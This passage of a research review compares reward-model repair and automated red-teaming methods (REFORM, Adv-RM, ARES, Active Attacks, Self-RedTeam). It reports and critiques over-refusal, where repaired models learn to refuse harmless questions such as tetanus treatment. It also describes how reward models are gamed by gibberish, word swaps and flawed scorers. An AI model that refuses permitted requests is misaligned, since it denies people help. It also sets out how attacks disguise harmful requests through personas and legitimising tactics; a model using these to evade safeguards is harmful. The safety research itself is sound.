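Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data (42,537 training pairs) and PKU BeaverTails (about 75,000). They built reward models from Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They changed the test answers in four ways: making them wordier, capitalising harmful words, repeating them and misspelling them. They measured robustness as the percentage drop in the reward model's accuracy after these changes, so lower was better.

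Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement of 35% to 45% in the version published at a 2026 computational linguistics conference. If this refers to the drop in accuracy, a change that had cut accuracy by 20% would now cut it by 11% to 13%. The improvement was not uniform, and the repaired models did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals.

Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Helpful–Harmless and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test set has 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about 3 and 9 more mistakes, which could well be chance. But full retraining was necessary. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.3%.

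A weakness of the robustness test is that it measures whether the reward model still prefers the answer that people chose, even if both answers are harmful. In the cyberattack example, repeating the harmful words in the chosen answer lowered its score from 3.3 to −8.4 under the original reward model, but raised it from 3.4 to 8.8 under the repaired one. This counts as an improvement because the chosen answer still ranks first. The test cannot show whether a refusal now ranks above that answer, which a developer would want to know.

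Pathmanathan and Huang also trained language models with the repaired reward model and had Gemini grade how harmful their answers were. The answers were slightly less harmful when the reward model picked the best of 16, and they were also less harmful after reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. Readability stayed about the same, but the answers became slightly less varied in meaning with both training methods. These results are direct evidence of a safety benefit, which the Adv-RM experiments do not provide, though the gains look modest and the paper shows the harm scores only in charts.

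Gemini gave its best mark to a model that declined the request, so the grading could not detect over-refusal. The individual examples are mixed. The original reward model scored a plain factual answer to "What is crack cocaine?" at −19.6, and the repaired model scored it at 6.1. Scores from different reward models are not directly comparable, but the repair seems to have corrected a bias against a harmless answer. In another case, a user asked what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The annotators had preferred an answer suggesting glitter or confetti, and REFORM produced a refusal as a new "good" answer. Ranking that refusal above a suggestion that could cause an allergic reaction is reasonable. But many such examples could teach the reward model to favour refusals generally, and Pathmanathan and Huang report no separate test on harmless requests that would reveal this.

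### What the two methods assume, cost and miss

| | Adv-RM | REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| What stands in for the truth | A low score from a second reward model | Human preferences, as imitated by two language models |
| Errors it looks for | Bad answers scored too high | Bad answers scored too high and good ones scored too low |
| New training pairs | About 1,000 per round | About 10% of the original number |
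| Computing cost | Three times ordinary training | Not reported |
| Main evidence | General answer quality | Harmfulness |

Both methods can add wrong labels to the training data. Suppose R₂ unfairly penalises any answer that mentions drugs, while R₁ correctly accepts factual ones. Adv-RM would reward its attacker for writing those factual answers, then train R₁ to reject them. R₁ would pick up R₂'s bias, and the language model would probably over-refuse as a result. Adv-RM also never searches for good answers that R₁ underrates, so it would not find the same bias if R₁ already had it.

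REFORM has a different problem. While the reward model pushes the "good" writer towards low-scoring text, the writer may produce an answer that really is bad. REFORM would then record the correct low score as a mistake and train the reward model to prefer the bad answer. The filter would not catch this because it checks only the scores. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini and GPT-4 assess a sample of the new answers but did not use those assessments to remove bad training examples. They recommend a further round of human labelling where developers can afford it.

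Bukharin and colleagues report that ordinary training took 224 GPU-hours, with 32 for the reward model and 192 for the language model. Each Adv-RM round adds 192 for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. REFORM avoids training an attacker by reinforcement learning, but it needs two specially prepared language models and a full retraining of the reward model. Its search is also slow. With five candidates per token and the 512-token limit in the published code, a single answer can require 2,560 evaluations by the reward model.

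Unlike *ARES*, which repairs the reward model and the language model together, neither method starts with prompts that break the language model. Adv-RM's longer stable training is therefore not evidence that a safety loop could run two to three times longer. REFORM's lower harm scores are more relevant, but they come from fixed preference datasets, and the prompts did not change in response to the repaired model.

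Errors that both Adv-RM's and REFORM's searches miss may be common. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model against one kind of attack at a time, then tested it against others. Training on word swaps chosen with access to the model's internals cut that attack's success rate from 95% to 68%, but a search that chose natural-looking replacement words still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. Combining four kinds of training gave the best overall protection. The natural-looking swaps then needed more edits but still succeeded 97% of the time.

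The combined training was still useful. Language models trained with a similarly repaired 8-billion-parameter reward model drifted less from their starting point, and an LLM judge preferred their answers in 46% of comparisons, against 43% for models trained with the ordinary reward model. These results, like Adv-RM's, are about general quality.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for high-scoring responses outside readable language, which neither Adv-RM nor REFORM is designed to do. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 scored at least 97.6% of their meaningless responses above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random gibberish scored very low, so the reward model did not simply favour unfamiliar text. A language model in ordinary training would be less likely to find these responses, because Zhang and colleagues removed the usual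 penalty for drifting from the starting model. But their attacker needed only the reward model's scores, which any model trained by reinforcement learning also receives.

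## ARES: repairing the reward model before the language model

Adv-RM and REFORM search for any error in a reward model, whether or not a particular language model would exploit it. *ARES*, which Liang, Ma and colleagues at Amazon and Stony Brook University released in April 2026, attacks a target language model and its reward model together. The most serious failures it looks for are harmful answers that the target gives and the reward model scores highly. These are the most serious because reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely.

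ARES first repairs the reward model on the failures it finds, then uses the repaired version to train the target language model. ARES also reports a run that repairs only the target. Comparing the two runs gives some idea of how much a flawed reward model limits safety training.

### Building the attacks

The attacker model is an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that no longer refuses requests. Liang and colleagues don't train it further. For each attack they give it four components to combine:

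- **Topic:** the kind of harm.
- **Persona:** who claims to be asking.
- **Goal:** what the target is supposed to produce.
- **Tactic:** the setting or argument that makes the request look legitimate.

In one of the paper's examples, the topic is faked video evidence, the persona is a forensics expert, the goal is a realistic example and the tactic is a courtroom demonstration. There are 6 categories of topic, 10 of persona, 8 of goal and 12 of tactic, which makes 5,760 combinations, and each category contains several specific entries. The attacks therefore start out varied, whereas OpenAI's red teamer needed a reward for diversity to produce varied attacks.

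The attacker writes each request twice, once openly and once disguised as routine professional writing. It also writes a harmful answer, which does what the prompt asks, and a safe one. The prompt and the two answers form a triplet that can serve as a preference pair, with the safe answer chosen and the harmful one rejected, so nobody has to label it.

ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, then removes prompts that it classifies as harmless. This should keep most harmless questions out of the repair data. But ShieldGemma can also misclassify harmful prompts, probably the best disguised ones, and ARES would discard these without trying them on the target.

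### Three types of failure

The target answers each remaining prompt, and an LLM judge scores the answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5 (detailed help with serious harm). The reward model scores the target's answer and the two answers the attacker wrote. These scores determine what ARES repairs.

| Type | Target's own answer | Reward model | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Scores the attacker's harmful answer highly | Reward model |
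| B | Harmful | Gives the target's answer a low score | Target |
| C | Harmful | Scores the target's answer highly | Both |

In a type B failure, the reward model is already right, so the target only needs more training on that kind of prompt. In a type A failure, the target behaves well, but later training could push it towards the answer the reward model overrates.

Type C is the case where more training does damage. Suppose the target writes four answers to a prompt, three refusals and one harmful answer. The reward model gives each refusal 5 points and the harmful answer 13. The average is 7, so training pushes the target towards the harmful answer (+6) and away from each refusal (−2). If a repaired reward model still gives each refusal 5 points but gives the same harmful answer 1, the average falls to 4. Training then pushes the target away from the harmful answer (−3) and towards each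 refusal (+1).

These types depend on the judge being right. Suppose the target gives a good answer to a harmless question that ShieldGemma let through. The reward model correctly scores the answer highly, but the judge flags it as unsafe. ARES would record a type C failure and train the reward model to reject the good answer. Adv-RM has the same weakness when its second reward model is wrong and the first is right.

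ARES also has no failure type for good answers that score too low, though REFORM does look for them. If the reward model already penalises harmless medical advice, ARES's search will not find that error. ARES relies on a public dataset to prevent over-refusal.

### Steering the search

For the first 500 rounds, ARES picks components at random. After that it favours those that have worked. Each component has a weight w, which sets how often ARES picks it from its category, and a success changes the weight to

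$$w' = \min\left\{w\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\,\min\left(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},\,1\right)\right),\; 0.15\right\}$$

where s_judge is the judge's harm score and s_rm is the reward model's score. With a weight of 0.05, a judge score of 4 and a reward score of 20, the new weight is

$$0.05 \times (1 + 0.16 + 0.10) = 0.063$$

ARES then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again, which lowers this one to about 0.062. If this component kept succeeding with the same scores and no other did, its weight would reach the cap of 0.15 on the sixth success. ARES also raises the weight of the whole category, on the theory that related components are likely to work too.

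Because the reward score appears in the formula, the search favours type C failures. If the reward model had given the same harmful answer −20, the weight would have risen only to 0.053. The formula is also sensitive to the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly gave a good answer 1 point and the reward model correctly gave it 20, the weight would rise by 14%, compared with 6% for the real type B failure just described. Enough such errors would shift the search towards subjects that the judge scores incorrectly.

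Liang and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.3 in place of 0.2. At 0.1 the search adapted slowly, and at 0.3 it risked settling on a few components despite the cap.

### The two repairs

The first repair fine-tunes the reward model on preference pairs. The rejected answer is the harmful one that the attacker wrote in type A pairs, and the target's own in type C pairs. Liang and colleagues add two public datasets, HelpSteer2 for general helpfulness and FalseReject to prevent over-refusal. Pathmanathan and Huang found that fine-tuning a reward model on new pairs alone reduced its accuracy almost to chance. By contrast, the ARES reward model's scores for general chat and reasoning fell by less than half a point, and the extra datasets are a likely reason the drop was so small.

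The second repair uses reinforcement learning to train the target on the prompts from type B and type C failures, again mixed with HelpSteer2 and FalseReject. The target writes four answers to each prompt, and the repaired reward model scores them.

*ARES* argues that developers must repair both the reward model and the target, starting with the reward model. The old reward model would keep rewarding type C answers if they trained only the target, and the target would behave as before if they repaired only the reward model.

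### Results for the target

The target was Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward model was a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model also built on Qwen3. Liang and colleagues first trained the target for general helpfulness, then separately applied two kinds of safety training to the resulting model. One used 4,000 failures collected by ARES. The other used general safety data consisting of about 10,800 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Both went through the same two repair stages.

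| Test | After initial training | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam, safe answers | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| StrongReject, safe answers | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| HarmBench, safe answers | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safe answers | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

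With a different attacker model, built on Ministral, the HarmBench result was 0.96 and over-refusal was 0.09, so the method evidently doesn't depend on one attacker.

The largest gain was on the RedTeam prompts. The paper does not describe them, but their name suggests that they resemble the prompts ARES trains on. Results on HarmBench and StrongReject are better evidence because other researchers wrote those benchmarks.

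Surprisingly, ARES did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF data. Noisy labels may be part of the reason, since *CleanRM* found that correcting label errors in the same dataset produced safer models. The judge's definition of safety may be another reason. Under its instructions, the target should not comply with the request, and the reported safety rate counts only answers that score 0. A vague answer with no usable detail scores 1 and counts as unsafe. MART's answer about skipping taxes, which listed legal savings, might also have failed by this standard. The safety rate is therefore close to a refusal rate, which is reasonable for blatantly harmful requests but undervalues careful answers to ambiguous ones.

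Over-refusal rose only from 0.07 to 0.10 with ARES, so its results did not come from making the target refuse everything. The increase is about 7 more refusals if the test used all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts, and a difference that small could be chance.

Much of this result depended on the public datasets. Without FalseReject, over-refusal rose to 0.19 while the StrongReject score improved slightly, to 0.99. A developer who looked only at safety would have preferred this version. Without HelpSteer2, over-refusal was 0.14 and the MMLU score fell to 0.51.

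In ARES, the safe answer is preferred in every pair from the search, and it is presumably often a refusal. A reward model trained on these pairs alone could easily learn to prefer refusals in general. Mu and colleagues had a similar problem at OpenAI when their safety data contained too few refusals marked as bad answers. Because FalseReject is in the training data for both repairs, the experiment cannot show whether it helped mainly by correcting the reward model or by giving the target model harmless prompts to train on.

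### Results for the reward model

Liang and colleagues tested the reward model on *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) before and after its repair. The safety part of this benchmark has 740 pairs of responses. The correct choice is a refusal in 490 of them and a helpful answer in the other 250, which use harmless requests from XSTest.

| Safety pairs | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
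| Dangerous requests | 100 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Offensive requests | 100 | 99.0% | 100% |
| DoNotAnswer | 136 | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | 95.5% | 100% |
| XSTest, should help | 250 | 95.2% | 93.4% |

The repaired reward model made 22 fewer mistakes on DoNotAnswer and four or five more on the harmless requests. This is a net improvement if the two kinds of mistake matter equally, but the reward model improved on every group where refusing was right and got worse on the only group where refusing was wrong. The target model also over-refused more.

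The paper reports that the safety average rose from 93.2% to 97.6%, but the two figures appear to be weighted differently. The first weights each pair equally, which is the benchmark's rule. The second matches an average that weights each of the five groups equally, so the 136 DoNotAnswer pairs count as much as the 250 harmless ones. Under the benchmark's rule, the second figure would be about 96.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 4.4.

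*ARES* describes DoNotAnswer as complex adversarial instructions, while Lambert and colleagues describe it simply as questions that language models should refuse. The improvement shows that the repair helped with questions outside the training data. It is weaker evidence that the reward model can now recognize disguises like those the attacker uses, which the paper does not test separately on new prompts.

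### How much the reward model was holding back

Comparing ARES with general safety data cannot answer this question, because both versions involved retraining the reward model. Liang and colleagues' test of different attack methods provides a better comparison. They trained only the target, using 3,000 successful prompts from each method, and kept the original reward model.

| Safety training | Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | Over-refusal |
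|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond initial training | Original | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 3,000 ARES prompts | Original | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 10,800 general safety pairs | Retrained on those pairs | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 ARES samples | Repaired | 0.91 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 4,000 ARES samples | Repaired | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Training on 3,000 ARES prompts with the original reward model cut unsafe answers on HarmBench from 25% to 14%. Repairing both models with 2,000 samples cut them to 9%. Data volume does not explain the gap, since the better result used a third less data. The target model probably trained on fewer than 2,000 attack prompts, because type A failures are used only to repair the reward model.

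This is good evidence that the reward model was a bottleneck, though it did not stop all progress. With the original reward model, the target still achieved more than half of the total improvement on HarmBench and 15 of the 18 points on StrongReject. The old reward model must already have been able to detect many of the failures, and the repair mattered most for the harmful answers that remained.

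The choice of attacks also mattered. When ARES picked its components at random instead of learning from successes, its HarmBench score fell from 0.95 to 0.88 and its StrongReject score from 0.97 to 0.91, even with the full repair. This was no better than general safety data on HarmBench and slightly worse on StrongReject. The effects of the search and the repair are hard to separate because a better search also finds more reward-model errors to repair. But a developer who copied the two-stage repair without the adaptive search might gain little.

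The attack prompts also affected over-refusal, the target's tendency to refuse harmless requests. The researchers rebuilt three earlier attack methods, including FERRET, and trained the target on the prompts these methods produced, using the original reward model. HarmBench results ranged from 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.86 for ARES, and over-refusal ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, compared with 0.09. The reward model was the same in every case, so the differences in over-refusal came from the prompts.

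The cleanest test of whether reward-model quality is the bottleneck would train the target twice on the same prompts, once with the old reward model and once with the repaired one. *ARES* comes close to this test but doesn't run it. A second useful test would train the target on ordinary safety prompts with the repaired reward model, to see whether the repair helps without specially chosen attacks.

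The differences could also be partly due to chance. The *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) that Liang, Ma and colleagues submitted with the paper states that the results come from single runs. Initial training lowered the target's MMLU score from 0.57 to 0.48. From there, general safety training raised it to 0.61 and ARES raised it to 0.56. Safety data is unlikely to teach general knowledge, so training can evidently move scores by several points for other reasons. Without repeat runs, the size of the HarmBench gap between 0.86 and 0.91 is unreliable.

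The models were also small, with a 1.7-billion-parameter target and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. A larger target might find errors in the reward model that this one could not, which would make the repair more important. It might also start with fewer of the simple failures that ARES fixed.

### The order of the repairs

*ARES* does not test repairing the target model before the reward model. In a single pass, this order would probably produce a model much like the target-only version, because the target would train with the old reward model. The effect over several passes is less obvious.

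Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a similar process without the attacks. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences from a much larger gold reward model, retrained the reward model and trained a 410-million-parameter language model. The reward models became more robust from round to round, especially when trained on the data from all rounds together. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

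The language model's starting point made a large difference. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model in every round was reliable, but models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even though the reward model had improved. This supports repairing the reward model first, as ARES does, since a language model trained too far on a bad reward model may be hard to fix later. It also suggests that developers who repeat ARES should consider restarting the language model from an earlier version each time, and should keep the failures from previous rounds. These experiments used ordinary instructions, so the pattern may differ for safety fine-tuning.

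### Can the judge be trusted?

An LLM judge uses the same written rubric to identify the target's failures and to measure its final safety. *ARES* argues that this is not circular because the repaired reward model, not the judge, supplies the reward when the target trains. This weakens the judge's influence on training but does not remove it, because the judge still decides which of the target's answers become rejected examples for the reward model and which prompts the target trains on. If the judge marks any mention of drug doses as unsafe, the reward model could learn the same rule, the target could stop mentioning doses, and the judge would then rate the target as safer.

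Liang and colleagues checked the judge on 100 prompts and answers from the discovery phase. Three people labelled each answer as safe or unsafe using the judge's rubric. They agreed with the judge on every answer it had called safe and on 96% of those it had called unsafe. According to the checklist, all three were colleagues from the same research team. Their agreement shows that the judge applied the rubric as the team intended. Outsiders might disagree with the rubric itself, particularly the rule that an evasive answer counts as unsafe.

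A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% of the safe labels and 97% of the unsafe ones. This makes it less likely that the labels reflect one model's quirks, but different judges can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request where people consistently disagreed with them. When all the other judges in that study were wrong about an answer, the remaining judge could be right as little as 17% of the time.

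The human check is much more encouraging than the results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where people confirmed only about 22% of an automatic judge's flags. Part of the difference is probably the standard, since people in that study counted an evasive answer or indirect refusal as harmless. The attacks also differed, and some in that study produced garbled text that is hard to judge, while the ARES prompts are coherent.

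Developers could also allow for the judge's errors during training. *CleanRM* uses a small set of verified labels to estimate two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad response gets a good one. For a response labelled good, it replaces the usual loss with

$$\tilde{\ell}_{\text{good}} = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_{\text{good}} - \mu\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

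where ℓ_good and ℓ_bad are the losses the response would have under each label. The formula for a response labelled bad swaps the two labels and the two error rates.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of good answers and never misses harm. Flagged answers keep their ordinary loss, while answers labelled good get 1.11ℓ_good − 0.11ℓ_bad. Over many good answers, of which the judge flags a tenth, the average is

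$$0.9\,(1.11\,\ell_{\text{good}} - 0.11\,\ell_{\text{bad}}) + 0.1\,\ell_{\text{bad}} \approx \ell_{\text{good}}$$

so the errors cancel out. CleanRM estimates the rates separately for each response because ambiguous answers attract more wrong labels than clear ones. Its formula applies to single labelled responses, and ARES would have to adapt it for preference pairs. It also needs a person to verify some labels, and the estimated error rates have to be about right.

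### What was left after one repair

When Liang and colleagues attacked the system again after the repair, the share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They report that the remaining failures involved more complex reasoning or ambiguous cases, where people could disagree about whether an answer was harmful. A judge is also most likely to be wrong in these cases.

The 96% agreement is the judge's precision when most attacks were succeeding. Precision falls as successes become rare, so we can't use that figure to conclude that about 4.1 of the 4.3 points are real. The relevant figure for that estimate is the judge's false-positive rate.

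The first-round figures give a rough estimate of the judge's false-positive rate. Suppose the 63.5% is the share of the target's answers that the judge flagged. If 4% of those flags were wrong, the judge wrongly flagged about 2.5% of all answers. Adding the 36.5% that it called safe brings the truly safe share to about 39%. The false-positive rate is then 2.5 out of 39, or about 6.5%. At that rate, the judge would flag more than 4.3% of second-round answers even if the target were perfectly safe.

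The true false-positive rate must therefore have been lower in the second round, or the estimate is too high. Some first-round discoveries were type A, where the target answered safely. If these made up a third of the total, the estimate drops to about 2.9%. The human check also used a sample of only 100. If that sample had the same mix as the first round, the 96% rests on two or three disagreements among roughly 64 flagged answers. Even if just 1% of the judge's first-round flags were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 1.7%, and errors would account for nearly 40% of the second-round flags.

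Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, deal with the same problem at Pinterest, where violations are rare and a language model labels the content. If θ is the true share of violations, r the share of violations that the labeller catches and f its false-positive rate, then

$$\text{measured share} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{\text{measured share} - f}{r - f}$$

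The next table applies this to the 4.3%. It assumes that each discovery is a flagged answer and that the judge misses no harm, as in the human check.

| Judge's false-positive rate | True failure rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 22% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 45% |
| 3% | 1.3% | 69% |
| 4% | 0.3% | 93% |

Judge error could thus account for much of the remainder, possibly nearly all of it. The judge's error rate may be low in the second round, because a repaired target probably refuses plainly, and plain refusals are easy to grade. In MART, the scorer's false-positive rate fell by more than a factor of three over training. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy varies with the model it is grading, so accuracy measured on the target before its repair may not hold afterwards.

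As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues correct their figures once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For ARES that would be 0.43%, and a check of 100 answers cannot show that a judge is that accurate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, supply a formula for the uncertainty that remains after a correction like this one. When harm is rare and the judge seldom misses it, nearly all the uncertainty comes from

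$$\frac{(1-\theta)^2\, f(1-f)}{m\,(r-f)^2}$$

where m is the number of truly safe answers that people have checked. This is a variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times its square root on either side. If f is 2%, the 39 or so safe answers in the ARES sample would leave an uncertainty of more than 4 percentage points either way, about as large as the 4.3% itself. Getting it down to 1 point would take about 750. A cheaper way to find false successes is to have people read only the flagged answers from the second round. Even 5,000 attempts would produce only about 215 of them.

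These errors do not necessarily make ARES look better than it is. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of safe answers from every model, the reported unsafe rates on HarmBench of 12% with general safety data and 5% with ARES would correspond to true rates of about 8% and 1%, a larger relative difference. The comparison would be misleading if the judge made more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

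*ARES* argues that removing the last failures would typically make the target refuse too much and become less useful. This is plausible, but the paper reports no second repair, so its results do not show it. If many of the remaining flags are wrong, a second repair would certainly risk this, because the reward model would learn to reject acceptable answers. But if most of the flags mark real failures, better attacks and a more accurate judge might still improve safety with little extra refusal or loss of usefulness.

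The 4.3% also applies only to the kind of attack ARES makes. The second round appears to have used the same components as the first, and the target had already trained on thousands of prompts built from them. Liang and colleagues note that their method covers single-turn text prompts and is not designed to stop techniques such as adding optimised strings of characters to a prompt. A target could resist nearly all ARES prompts and still be vulnerable to such techniques.

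Repeating the process would also become difficult for lack of data. ARES stops searching after 15,000 attempts, which at a discovery rate of 4.3% would yield about 645 failures, even if all of them were real. The first round yielded 4,000. ARES learns which components to combine, but its attacker model doesn't get better at writing prompts.

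## Active Attacks, Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red: attacking a target that keeps improving

ARES ran short of failures partly because its attacker model never improved. This suggests that safety training may stall even when the scorer is good enough, because the attacks are too similar, the attacker is too weak, or there is too little compute. Three systems test this explanation by attacking a target that changes during the search. Active Attacks retrains the target in stages so that old attacks stop working. Self-RedTeam trains one model as both attacker and target, and OpenAI's GPT-Red trains separate models against each other with far more compute.

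### Active Attacks: making old attacks worthless

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, start with an attacker of the kind that produces each prompt in proportion to its reward, a method called GFlowNet. If s(x) is the average probability of harm that the scorer gives the target's answers to prompt x, the attacker should write x with probability

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{s(x)/\beta}$$

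where p_ref is the attacker before training and β is 0.1. With so small a β, modest differences in score matter a great deal. Suppose two prompts are equally natural, and one scores 0.95 and the other 0.60. The attacker should write the first about 33 times as often, so in practice it may hardly explore the second.

Yun and colleagues change the scores by fine-tuning the target. After every 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps, they have the target write refusals to the successful prompts found so far, then fine-tune it on those refusals. If this lowers the first prompt's score to 0.05, the attacker should now write the second prompt about 245 times as often as the first. Easy weaknesses therefore disappear early, and the attacker has to look for harder ones.

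Yun and colleagues also reset the attacker to its starting state after each of these repairs, because it has specialised in attacks that no longer work. They empty its replay buffer, the store of past prompts and scores it learns from, because those scores came from the old version of the target and would steer the new attacker back to the same weaknesses. They keep the successful prompts in a separate collection. At the end, they fine-tune the target on prompts from all the rounds together, so that the last round doesn't dominate.

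The next table gives the share of attacks that worked after this final training, averaged over four small open models. The columns are the attacks used in the test.

| Prompts used to train the target | Ordinary GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Attacker with a novelty reward | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.2% | 0.4% |

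The paper's headline gain of more than 400 times compares attack success rates against two differently trained versions of one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The ordinary method's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the version trained by Active Attacks, while Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the version trained by the ordinary method. The 31.28% figure varied a lot over three runs, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. The advantage is still clear, since it appears on all four targets.

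The repairs added only 1 hour 18 minutes (5.76%) to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes, and the reinforcement-learning methods all made the same number of reward queries. Prompts found by attacking the 1.5-billion-parameter model also protected nine other models of up to 70 billion parameters, which then resisted 97% to 99% of the test attacks.

So changing how the attacker explored made a large difference, with the same scorer and nearly the same compute. This supports the rival view, but Llama Guard 2, the classifier SEAS used, both supplied the reward and measured the results. The evaluation also limited the target's answers to 30 tokens, so the classifier scored only the beginning of each answer.

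Several of the paper's examples of successful attacks look harmless. They include questions about the standard treatment for tetanus, Spanish laws against attacking people, and how to prevent others from accessing your network. Llama Guard 2 has a hazard category for specialised medical, legal and financial advice, so counting the tetanus question as a successful attack may follow its policy rather than be an error. Either way, the method would train the target to refuse a reasonable question. A more varied search can make this worse because it finds harmless prompts in more subjects that the scorer flags.

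Yun and colleagues report no over-refusal test. Scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but a model can do well on those and still refuse harmless questions about tetanus. They also tried another classifier, HarmAug-Guard, and Active Attacks again found more harmful and more varied prompts than the ordinary method. The success rate reported for Active Attacks with HarmAug-Guard, 87.35%, is identical to the one with Llama Guard 2, including the margin of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake. The search probably works with other classifiers too, but these results don't show whether either classifier's judgments were right.

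### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Self-play is training in which a model improves by competing against itself or against models that are learning at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to red-teaming with a method called Self-RedTeam. One language model writes an attack, then answers it as the target, and training updates it for both roles at once. The model reasons before each turn, and each role's reasoning is hidden from the other, so the target can't see the attacker's plan.

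The attacker works from 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Without the harmless ones, the target could win by refusing everything. The attacker rewrites half the seeds in each group, hiding the purpose of harmful prompts and making harmless ones sound suspicious. The rest go to the target unchanged, so it also keeps training on plain requests.

WildGuard, the classifier that outperformed Llama Guard 2 on jailbreaks, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The target gains one amount if its answer is harmless and loses that amount if it is harmful. It gains or loses a second amount depending on whether it refuses only when it should. The attacker's reward is the negative of the target's. The table uses invented values of 1 for the first amount and 0.5 for the second.

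| Prompt | Target's answer | For harm | For refusal | Target's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without refusing | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Both models also get a small reward for using the right format, and the attacker gets another if WildGuard gives its rewritten prompt the same label as the original prompt.

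If WildGuard labels a harmless question as harmful, a refusal earns 1.5 and a helpful answer only 0.5, which trains the target to over-refuse. If it recognises a harmful prompt but misses the harm in the answer, a refusal still earns 1.5 and the harmful answer 0.5, which is a useful safeguard. But if the prompt is disguised well enough that WildGuard misses the harm in both the prompt and the answer, the harmful answer earns 1.5 and the refusal 0.5. Self-play tends not to explore these most serious errors, because the attacker loses reward when the target's answer looks safe and loses more when WildGuard relabels a harmful prompt as harmless.

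### What the equilibrium argument assumes

Liu and colleagues also prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, every answer the target gives is safe.

To prove this, let the scorer give −1 to an unsafe answer and at least 0 to a safe one, including any refusal. Suppose the target at equilibrium gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the target's reward at −1. But the target could get at least 0 by always refusing, so it would change its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

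"Safe" here means that the scorer gives the answer 0 or more. Suppose it scores a polite set of dangerous instructions at 0.8. The target then scores higher by giving those instructions than by refusing, which scores 0, and the answer counts as safe under the theorem. On this argument, the scorer would still limit safety even with an ideal attacker and unlimited compute, because neither player gains by exposing the scorer's error.

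The theorem has other conditions that real training may not meet. Liu and colleagues don't claim that training reaches an equilibrium. The proof also treats the target's answer to each prompt as fixed, but a language model picks its words partly at random, so an average reward above 0 still allows some unsafe answers. Finally, the theorem fits the reward in practice only if avoiding harm is worth more than refusing correctly. If the two were worth the same, a harmful answer to a harmless question would total exactly 0 and count as safe.

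### What Self-RedTeam gained, and from what

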